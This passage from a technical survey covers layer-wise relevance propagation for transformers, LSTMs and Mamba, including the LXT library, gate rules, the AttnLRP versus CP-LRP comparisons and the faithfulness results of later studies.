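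The two versions need different commands. In the explicit version, the user starts the backward pass with the value of the logit and reads the relevance directly from the gradient, as LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* shows. Multiplying by the embeddings again would be a mistake. For vision transformers, both versions rely on Zennit for the γ-rule, and the examples run 15 combinations of γ values, from which the user chooses by eye.

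LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the description of version 2.1, lists these model families:

| Model family | Status |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, vision transformers | Supported |
| Qwen 3 | Experimental, relevance skewed towards the first token |
| GPT-2 | Supported, best with contrastive explanations |

The Qwen 3 warning is serious for anyone who wants to know which words mattered, because a large relevance on the first token may be an artefact. One possible cause is that many language models attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is.

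Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, which causes problems for LRP. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the model's probabilities, so logits of −30 and −32 are equivalent to 10 and 8. But LRP explains the logit itself, so when the logit is negative, the total relevance tends to be negative too, and the heatmap's signs can flip, especially for short prompts. A contrastive explanation starts with 1 at the chosen word and $-1/N$ at each of the others, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. It therefore explains roughly how far the word's logit is above the average, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. LXT also offers CP-LRP for GPT-2, since Arras and colleagues found that it worked better than AttnLRP on that model.

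Only the faster version of LXT is now maintained. The explicit version has ready-made code for Mixtral and T5, two of the model types in the original experiments, but neither is listed for the faster version. The licence allows free use only for personal and scientific purposes because LRP is patented.

### Adding a new model to LXT

Supporting another transformer takes only a few lines of code if it consists of familiar parts. The developer has to make four changes:

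1. Wrap each activation function so that it passes relevance on unchanged.
2. Halve the gradient after the multiplication in gated feed-forward networks.
3. Halve the gradient at both matrix products in attention. Fast attention routines combine these products into a single call, so the developer halves the gradients of the query and key before the call and that of the output after it.
4. Stop the gradient through the standard deviation or root mean square in normalisation layers.

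The developer can edit the model's source code or patch it from outside. If the model follows Hugging Face's usual structure, the developer can reuse LXT's existing patches for attention, normalisation and feed-forward blocks, then put the new code in its own file and add it to LXT's table of models. Hugging Face changes its models often, which can break either approach. LXT 2.1 was tested with version 4.52.4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library.

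If a developer forgets one of the changes, PyTorch uses the ordinary gradient and raises no error. Missing the multiplication in a gated network, for example, doubles the total relevance passing through that block. Comparing the sum of the relevances with the logit is less helpful in AttnLRP than in other forms of LRP, because the softmax absorbs an amount that changes with every input. Temporarily switching to CP-LRP and setting the model's biases to zero gives a stricter check. The sum should then match the logit, and any large difference points to a mistake outside the softmax.

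## Gates and state-space layers: from LSTM to Mamba (2017–2024)

A gate multiplies a signal by another number that controls how much of the signal passes. Gates are older than transformers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), once the leading network for speech and language, has three of them. It reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells:

$$c_t = i_t\,z_t + f_t\,c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

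Here $z_t$ is new information. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much the cell passes on. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current input and the network's previous outputs, so its value lies between 0 and 1.

### All relevance to the signal

The basic LRP rules cover the sums in these formulas but not the products. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a very simple rule for the products, often called signal-take-all:

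$$R_{\text{signal}} = R, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = 0.$$

For example, suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8 to give 0.4, and the product's relevance is also 0.4. The signal receives all of that relevance, even though closing the gate would reduce the product to zero.

Arras and colleagues defended this by pointing out that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If the gate fell to 0.1, the product would be only 0.08 and would receive less relevance from the layer above. CP-LRP later treated attention the same way, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that detaching the gate and computing gradient × input gives exactly this rule.

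Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, added a justification from deep Taylor decomposition. The method expands the product around a nearby point where it is zero. Because the sigmoid gate never reaches zero, the signal must be zero at that point. The gate keeps its actual value at the nearest such point, so its term in the expansion is zero. The result is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no activation function, and approximate for the usual hyperbolic tangent.

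They also compared signal-take-all with three alternatives, which divide relevance equally, in proportion to the two values, or in proportion to their absolute values. The first test removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences. Signal-take-all was about as good as leave-one-out scores at finding the words that supported the correct class, while the three alternatives were hardly better than a random order.

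The other test used LSTMs with a single memory cell, trained to add two numbers from a longer sequence. Under signal-take-all, each number's relevance correlated almost perfectly with its value, and the two together received 99.95% of the total absolute relevance. With the equal split, the correlations were 0.29 for the earlier number and 0.51 for the later one, and the two together received only 54%. One likely reason is that the equal split gives half the relevance to the forget gate at every step, so less than a thousandth of the relevance reaches what the cell stored ten steps earlier. For subtraction, only signal-take-all and gradient × input gave the right correlation for both numbers.

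*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also adopted the rule, treating gates as weights that change from step to step. LRP and DeepLIFT, both using signal-take-all, did best among the methods it compared at finding the word that determines a verb's form.

### When the gate carries the information

Signal-take-all assumes that a gate only controls information and doesn't contain any, but training doesn't guarantee this. In the arithmetic tests, results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suspected that these networks were using their gates to store the numbers.

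They found a clearer failure of signal-take-all in a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of events. The moneybag opened an input gate, which let the network count coins. In the example episode, signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The equal and proportional splits both gave relevance to the moneybag, although some relevance got stuck in the gate of the first time step.

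*RUDDER* (2018), which uses explanations of this kind to assign delayed rewards to earlier actions, warns of the same problem. It proposes an LSTM whose gates receive only the outputs of other memory cells and no external input, so that relevance can reach the input only through the signal. The LSTM in the moneybag game had this design, but its gate still carried the decisive information.

The right rule for a given gate is also not always obvious. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) explains a model that calculates attention weights for brain scans by combining a signal and a gate. The paper replaces signal-take-all with a new rule that resembles the split by absolute values.

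### Squeeze-and-excitation blocks

Image classifiers also contain gates. EfficientNet, for example, uses squeeze-and-excitation blocks throughout. Each block averages every channel over the whole image, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification using EfficientNet Architectures* (2020) describes. A small network then turns these averages into one factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the block multiplies each channel by its factor.

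When Pahde and colleagues tested LRP on EfficientNet, they applied signal-take-all to the gates, which leaves all the relevance with the channel and gives none to the factor that scales it. This may hide the influence of context. For example, if grass in the background raised the factor of a channel that detects wool, the grass would get no relevance for helping the network recognise a sheep. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because they compared networks with and without merged batch normalisation, not different rules for the gate.

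Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, used the same rule for NFNets, a family of classifiers that resemble ResNet but have no batch normalisation. They implemented it by multiplying the block's input $z$ by a detached copy of the ratio between output and input, $[a/z]_{\text{const}}$, and treated GELU the same way. Their first version produced artefacts in some images where a denominator was close to zero, so they set the detached ratio to zero whenever the denominator was at most 0.001 in absolute value. For a gate, detaching the factor itself avoids the division.

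Adapting LRP to NFNets required seven separate cases, including ones for skip connections, pooling and the first convolution, so the gate rule was only a small part of the work.

### What a state-space layer does

Mamba is a 2023 architecture for sequences that competes with the transformer. Its main component is a state-space layer, which reads the sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the state, $h_t$:

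$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ controls what the current token $x_t$ adds, and $C_t$ controls what the layer reads out. The layer's computation grows linearly with sequence length, whereas attention's grows quadratically.

Earlier state-space layers used the same three matrices for every token. Mamba's selective layer computes them from the current token, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. With fixed matrices, the layer would be linear and LRP-0 would apply directly. With selection, the layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which is the same difficulty that attention weights cause in a transformer.

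In each Mamba block, one branch sends the input through a convolution, an activation function and the state-space layer. Another branch computes a gate, and the block multiplies the two results.

### Finding the parts that break conservation

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted LRP to this architecture using Ali and colleagues' approach for transformers. They started with gradient × input, derived an equation for each component to compare the relevance entering and leaving it, and rewrote the three where the two amounts differed.

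**SiLU.** Mamba's activation function is $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The product rule for derivatives gives

$$x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \sigma'(x)\,x^2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

The left-hand side is the input's relevance and the first term on the right is the output's, so the last term is the error. If $\partial f/\partial y = 1$ and $x = 2$, the output's relevance is 1.76 but the input's is 2.18. At $x = -1$, the error shrinks the relevance instead, from −0.27 at the output to −0.07 at the input. Holding the sigmoid constant removes the last term, so the input receives exactly the output's relevance.

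**The selective state-space layer.** Here the error comes from the matrices. Let $\theta_t$ stand for $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$ together, and write $R(\cdot)$ for total relevance. Then

$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + \sum_{u} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial u}\,u,$$

where $u$ runs over the token $x_t$ and the old state $h_{t-1}$. The sum is the error.

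Suppose the state is a single number, with $h_{t-1}=2$, $x_t=2$, $A_t=0.5$ and $B_t=x_t/2=1$. The new state is $A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t = 1 + 2 = 3$. If this state is the score, gradient × input assigns 1 to the old state and 4 to the token, because the token also acts through $B_t$. The total is 5. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are held constant, the shares are 1 and 2, which sum to 3.

The output gate computes the block's output as $y = s\,g$, where $s$ comes from the state-space layer and $g$ from the gate branch. After the other two repairs, each factor by itself passes on the right amount of relevance, but the total doubles, as it does at any product under gradient × input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues halved the gradient so that $s$ and $g$ each get half of the relevance, the same split that AttnLRP uses.

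In PyTorch, the three changes amount to a few lines:

```
y = x * torch.sigmoid(x).detach()              # SiLU
A, B, C = A.detach(), B.detach(), C.detach()   # state-space layer
y = 0.5 * s * g + (0.5 * s * g).detach()       # output gate
```

Gradient × input on the modified model then gives the explanation, as in CP-LRP. For RMSNorm, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reused Ali and colleagues' rule. They checked two models and found that the relevances added up to roughly the output score, attributing the remaining gap to biases. On Mamba-130M, an explanation took 0.031 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for integrated gradients.

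### Faithfulness scores

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested Mamba language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and Vim-S, an image classifier with Mamba blocks. The language models classified film reviews (SST-2), short biographies by medical occupation, pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other (SNLI), and tweets by emotion. They removed inputs step by step, tracked the score of the predicted class, and measured the area between the two perturbation curves.

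Two of the comparison methods, attention rollout and MambaAttr, rewrite Mamba's computation as a form of attention. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. "LRP, normalisation rule only" uses LRP-0 and the RMSNorm rule without the three new repairs. The table shows results for the smallest language model and for Vim-S on ImageNet. Higher scores are better.

| Method | SST-2 | Biographies | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
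|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.79 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | 1.66 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.66 | 2.23 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 2.43 |
| MambaAttr | 1.19 | 3.13 | 0.51 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| LRP, normalisation rule only | 0.88 | 2.22 | 0.67 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
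| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 3.91 | 0.99 | 3.52 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP had the best score for all 13 combinations of model and dataset. Its relative lead was smallest for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the emotion data, where it scored 5.40 against 5.20 for LRP with only the normalisation rule. That older rule accounts for most of the improvement over gradient × input on the emotion data, and for much of it elsewhere.

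An ablation left out one repair at a time:

| Repairs in use | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space layer | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state-space repair matters by far the most, while the SiLU repair makes little difference. Without the state-space repair, the other two do more harm than good, since LRP with none of the three scored 0.88 and 2.55. Someone adapting LRP to a new architecture could therefore wrongly reject a useful rule by testing it before fixing the worst failure.

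Conservation is also a poor guide to choosing a gate rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried signal-take-all, which conserves relevance as the equal split does, at the output gate. It scored 1.577 on SST-2 and 3.592 on ImageNet, lower than leaving the gate without a repair, which doubles the relevance.

This is the reverse of the result for LSTMs, where signal-take-all worked and the equal split failed. The position of the gate may explain the difference. An LSTM's forget gate acts at every time step, so an equal split repeatedly halves the relevance of older inputs. Mamba's output gate lies outside the recurrence, so relevance passes through it once per block. The gates also use different activation functions. A sigmoid gate is half open when its weighted sum is zero, so LRP may have to divide a sizeable relevance by a number close to zero. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, which is zero at that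 point.

### What carries over to other architectures

Much of the procedure is routine. For a new model, one runs gradient × input, compares the total with the output, derives the error term for each component and detaches the quantity that causes it. The repairs for SiLU and the output gate also apply unchanged to other networks with these parts, including many language models with gated feed-forward layers. DynamicLRP, a later method, covers Mamba with rules for individual tensor operations instead of whole layers.

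The state-space layer was harder. Its state feeds both the current output and the next state, so the usual comparison of a layer's input and output doesn't work step by step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed two groups of quantities such that all the relevance leaving one arrives in the other. They found them by copying the current token into the state, so that $C_t$ could depend on the state alone. This leaves the layer's output unchanged, but it doesn't follow from any general recipe.

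The equations also don't determine which quantity to hold constant. Holding $s$ constant at the output gate would conserve relevance too, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ruled this out, without a test, because the state-space branch carries the information from distant tokens. Inside the state-space layer, they held the matrices constant, which leaves out the selection that distinguishes Mamba from its predecessors. If a token erases a state of 5 by setting $A_t$ to zero, it gets relevance only for what it writes into the new state. An equal split would give the matrices a share of the relevance but halve the relevance of older tokens at every step, as in an LSTM.

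The rules for the linear layers and convolutions came from a search. The language models did no better with the γ-rule than with LRP-0. For Vim-S, the best of eight combinations used the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in the convolutions only and scored 4.715, compared with 4.684 for LRP-0 throughout. Using the γ-rule everywhere reduced the score to 4.196. The γ-rule had brought the largest gains in vision transformers, so a setting that works for one image model may not suit another.

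## How the attention rules fared in later tests (2025–2026)

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also sends relevance through them to the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than CP-LRP on every model they tested. Later studies compared the two rules on other models and with other tests, with much less one-sided results.

### A product of three numbers

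AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues showed that with three factors the result depends on where the brackets are. In their example, $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12 and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

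| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

This violates implementation invariance, as merging batch normalisation can do under the z+-rule. It also weakens one argument for the equal split, which is that it matches the Shapley value for two factors. For three factors, the Shapley value is 8 each, and repeated halving doesn't give this for either grouping. Holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ constant, as CP-LRP does with queries and keys, would give the same result for both groupings, but $x_3$ would get the whole 24 and the other two factors nothing.

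Ordinary attention applies a softmax between its two matrix products, so the order of multiplication is fixed. Linear attention has no softmax, so the network can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The researchers You, Zeng and colleagues built one network for each order, with the same weights, and trained them on MNIST digits reduced to 14×14 pixels and treated as sequences of 196 tokens.

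The two networks gave the same outputs, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither map agreed with leave-one-out scores (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with those scores.

The correlations should be read with some caution because the networks classified only 85% of the digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. The researchers also scaled every map to sum to one before comparing the maps. Dividing by a negative total would reverse every sign in a map, which could explain some of the low and negative correlations.

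### Agreement with leave-one-out scores in BERT

The second experiment used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify the short film-review sentences of SST and the longer reviews of IMDB. You, Zeng and colleagues masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each explanation. They also ran the usual removal tests, taking out single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB.

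| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
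| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, but only slightly better on IMDB. In the removal tests, CP-LRP beat AttnLRP on every measure on IMDB. It lagged behind AttnLRP only on SST, and only when the most relevant tokens were removed first or in the combined score, although the paper describes it as lagging in the removal tests without this qualification.

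To find which layers caused the difference, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in selected layers. On SST, changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Changing layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly more than changing all twelve. They concluded that propagation through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

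The IMDB results fit this less well. Changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. But changing the last two improved the removal test score from 6.36 to 6.67.

The layer results also show that the 0.04 gap between the two complete methods on SST means little. Using CP-LRP's rule in layers 2 to 12 gave a combined removal score of 0.98, and using it in the first layer as well reduced the score by 0.19, to 0.79.

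### Why the two tests can disagree

Leave-one-out scores are measured on nearly intact inputs, while a removal curve is measured as more and more tokens are removed. The curve depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, whereas correlation with leave-one-out scores also depends on the size of each score. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

A single attention head shows how masking relates to the two rules. Let the output be $y=\sum_i p_i v_i$, and let its relevance be $y$. If we mask token $i$, the softmax spreads its weight over the remaining tokens, and the output falls by

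$$\frac{p_i\,(v_i-y)}{1-p_i}.$$

CP-LRP assigns $p_i v_i$ to the token. AttnLRP assigns half of that to the value, and its softmax rule gives the token's attention score $x_i$ the relevance

$$\tfrac12\,x_i\,p_i\,(v_i-y).$$

AttnLRP therefore includes the factor $p_i(v_i-y)$, which CP-LRP ignores, but multiplies it by the score. In the earlier head with values 4 and 2 and an output of 3.5, masking the first token lowers the output by 1.5 and masking the second raises it by 0.5. The softmax rule assigns relevances of 0.41 and −0.21 to the two scores, which have the right signs. But adding a constant to every score changes these relevances, and if both scores were lower by 3, they would be −0.15 and 0.36. Such errors may be one reason why AttnLRP agreed less well with leave-one-out on SST.

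You, Zeng and colleagues blame the softmax rule's linear approximation. When the scores are large but similar, attention looks nearly uniform, and the local slope may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. But their comparison can't establish this, because CP-LRP omits not only the softmax rule but also the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values.

Leave-one-out is not a neutral standard either when inputs interact. In the product of three numbers, setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor gets the full 24 and the scores sum to three times the output. When inputs can replace each other, leave-one-out understates their contributions. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with value 4 and one with value 0, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so that the output is 3.6. Masking either of the first two tokens lowers the output by only 0.33,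 because the other takes over most of its weight. Masking both lowers it by 3.6. CP-LRP gives each of them 1.8, which overstates their individual effects but adds up to exactly their joint effect.

Such redundancy may explain why leave-one-out itself did so badly on IMDB, where its removal score was less than half that of either LRP method. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in a long review, so deleting one word changes little. Leave-one-out scores are a poor standard for deciding which words together produced the answer, though they are the right one for measuring the effect of a single deletion.

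Redundancy also weakens the softmax rule. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this effect attention self-repair. The softmax redistributes weight to other tokens, so the gradient nearly vanishes even for influential attention scores. In the example, the output's slope with respect to the first score is 0.18, but would be 0.60 if the second token were absent. AttnLRP uses this slope in its softmax rule, so it also underestimates the score's importance.

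### Finding the subject of a verb

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues tested explanations without altering the input. They used sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The explanation starts from the difference between the logits of the two forms, and a good one should highlight the verb's subject. A grammar parser located the subjects in about 29,000 sentences. An earlier benchmark had taken the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. With the corrected labels, one method's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

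That method was ALTI-Logit, which also splits the logit into contributions and, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. Unlike LRP, it doesn't trace the contributions of the feed-forward blocks back to earlier tokens. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens, only for sentences the model got right.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
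|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

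AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, but both methods that treat attention weights as constant beat it on GPT-2. On BERT-base, the size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Arras, Puri and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking changed between model families. Llama's gated feed-forward blocks may have contributed, because AttnLRP's rule for gates produced about half of its gain over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2. But AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no such gates.

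This test measures whether an explanation picks out the word that a grammarian would. A model could also use other evidence, such as "these" before a plural noun, and an explanation that correctly showed this would score lower. Scores also depend on the measure used. When the researchers required every token outside the subject to have zero or negative relevance, most methods did worse than chance, and the researchers concluded that the requirement was unsuitable.

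The paper also corrects earlier accounts of the first LRP implementations for transformers. Those that Ali and colleagues and another group used in 2022 applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. The first implementation for a complete transformer followed in 2023. Ali and colleagues' results therefore show that their two rules improved on gradient × input, but not how well LRP performs when every layer has a suitable rule.

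### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. BERT and many vision transformers add a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$ at the input. Yarden Bakish, Itamar Zimerman and colleagues argued in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier methods lose the share of relevance that belongs to $P_i$. They recover it with the ε-rule for addition:

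$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(E_i+P_i).$$

If a token embedding has an entry of 3, the positional embedding adds 1, and the sum has a relevance of 4, the token gets 3 of that relevance and the position gets 1. A heatmap that counts only the token's share leaves out a quarter of the relevance. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, positional embeddings accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance.

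No relevance is lost, however, if a program reads it from the sum $E_i+P_i$. In that case, the new rule is useful mainly for separating the contribution of a token's content from that of its position. Bakish and colleagues add the two parts for their final maps, but they first discard each part's negative entries, so the result differs from the relevance of the sum.

LLaMA and many other recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an input and give it half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key. They then add up each position's positive relevance over all layers. This works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance to queries and keys.

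For rotary models, Bakish and colleagues base their case on a constructed model whose output depends only on position, and for which existing rules give every token zero relevance. The argument doesn't depend on lost relevance, because a fixed rotation is linear and existing rules can pass relevance through it. Their example leaves out the softmax, however. With a softmax, the weights would sum to one, and because all the values are equal, the output would be the same whatever the positions.

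The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives results for LLaMA 2-7b on IMDB reviews, with tokens added or removed in order of relevance. The first measure is the area under the curve of the class probability, and the second is the area under the squared change in the output.

| Map | Probability, adding (higher is better) | Change, adding (lower is better) | Probability, removing (higher is better) | Change, removing (lower is better) |
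|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 | 0.777 | 6.55 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.79 | 0.771 | 6.82 |
| Tokens and positions | 0.796 | 6.52 | 0.790 | 6.33 |
| The same, without separate positive sums for each layer | 0.759 | 7.12 | 0.758 | 7.16 |

The full method improved on AttnLRP in all four columns. The improvement came from the way it adds up the layers, because without the separate positive sums it was worse than AttnLRP in three columns. A position receives half of whatever its query and key receive, and these depend on the words as well as their order, which makes the strong result for positions alone less surprising.

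The gains were smaller when LLaMA 3-8B predicted the next word, where the probability measure rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. On DeiT, the new maps were better at identifying unimportant image patches at all three model sizes. When the most relevant patches were removed first, AttnLRP still scored better in three of six comparisons, including both for the smallest model.

### Constant weights and averaging in vision transformers

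Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, returned to constant attention weights and added a step to remove noise. They write each layer as $F(X)=L(X)\,X+B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation whose weights depend on the input. The derivative of such a layer has two parts:

$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X.$$

The first part describes what the layer does to this input. The second describes how the layer's weights would change if the input changed slightly, and the researchers drop it because it can vary a lot between similar images. In practice, they treat the attention weights, the standard deviation in layer normalisation and the gate inside activation functions such as GELU as constants. Up to this point, the method is close to CP-LRP.

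The new step reduces the grid patterns that appear because a vision transformer cuts each image into square patches. DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates it back. It does this 50 times and averages the maps. The object is in the same place in every map, but the grid lies at different angles and largely averages out. DAVE then multiplies the average by the original image.

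To test localisation, Wróbel and colleagues made mosaics of four images and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the image of the right class, where chance is 25%. They also measured the share that fell inside the box around the object in ordinary images. The table compares DAVE's percentages with those of AttnLRP and of Chefer and colleagues' combination of LRP and attention gradients.

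| Model | Mosaic, AttnLRP | Mosaic, Chefer | Mosaic, DAVE | Box, AttnLRP | Box, Chefer | Box, DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| DeiT-III-B | 53.8 | 52.3 | 65.8 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO | 37.5 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 83.4 |

DAVE had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons, with its largest leads in the mosaic test. It also kept the class probability highest when Wróbel and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first. DAVE averages over 50 forward and backward passes for each image. AttnLRP had no such averaging, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from constant weights. Averaging alone is not enough, because SmoothGrad's averaged gradients scored between 30% and 34% on the mosaics.

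*Playing the Network Backward* offers more direct evidence for holding the attention weights constant. Its method, which does this, placed 71.1% of the relevance on the object in ViT-B/16, against 64.4% for AttnLRP, and it also beat DAVE. When the ordinary gradient passed through the attention blocks instead, the figure fell to 62.4%. But AttnLRP was better at finding pixels whose removal lowered the score. Its area under the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better, was 6.43, compared with 7.48 for the method with the best localisation. A map can fit the object's outline more closely by leaving out background that the classifier used.

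### Which rule each kind of test favours

Two studies from 2026 compared the attention rules on more models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) used them to explain transformers that identify cell types from gene activity. The table gives the area between the perturbation curves for removing genes (higher is better).

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
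|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

The gap between the two LRP rules was small compared with their lead over gradient × input. In another model, which predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, swapping one rule for the other in part of the network hardly changed the ranking of the genes, with a rank correlation of 0.999 in one setting and 0.946 in another. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used explanations to diagnose mistakes by language models, and both rules had a fix rate of 100%, against 96.7% for plain gradients.

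Taken together, the direct comparisons look like this:

| Kind of test | Constant weights ahead | AttnLRP ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out | BERT on SST, and barely on IMDB | |
| Removing inputs in order of relevance | BERT on IMDB, Gemma2-2B | BERT on SST (barely), LLaMA 2, Pythia-410M, scGPT, vision transformers |
| Finding the subject of a verb | GPT-2 | BERT, Llama 3.2 |
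| Finding the object in an image | DAVE and the game-based method, both with further changes | |

Constant weights do better in tests that change one thing at a time. Jafari and colleagues also found that constant weights agreed closely with activation patching in language models, although they compared them with ordinary gradients, not AttnLRP. AttnLRP wins more of the removal tests, but the results depend at least as much on the model as on the test. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues therefore ran both rules on each cell-type model and kept the better one, choosing constant weights for Gemma2-2B and AttnLRP for the other two.

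## The limits of rules built by experts, and attempts to do without them (2023–2026)

Rules built by experts require someone to derive and program a rule for each new type of module, and to choose its settings for each new model even when the code already exists. The work of deriving and programming rules varies widely. Adding a transformer made of familiar parts to LXT takes a few lines of code, while NFNets needed seven separate cases and Mamba's state-space layer needed a derivation that follows no general recipe.

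### Choosing γ

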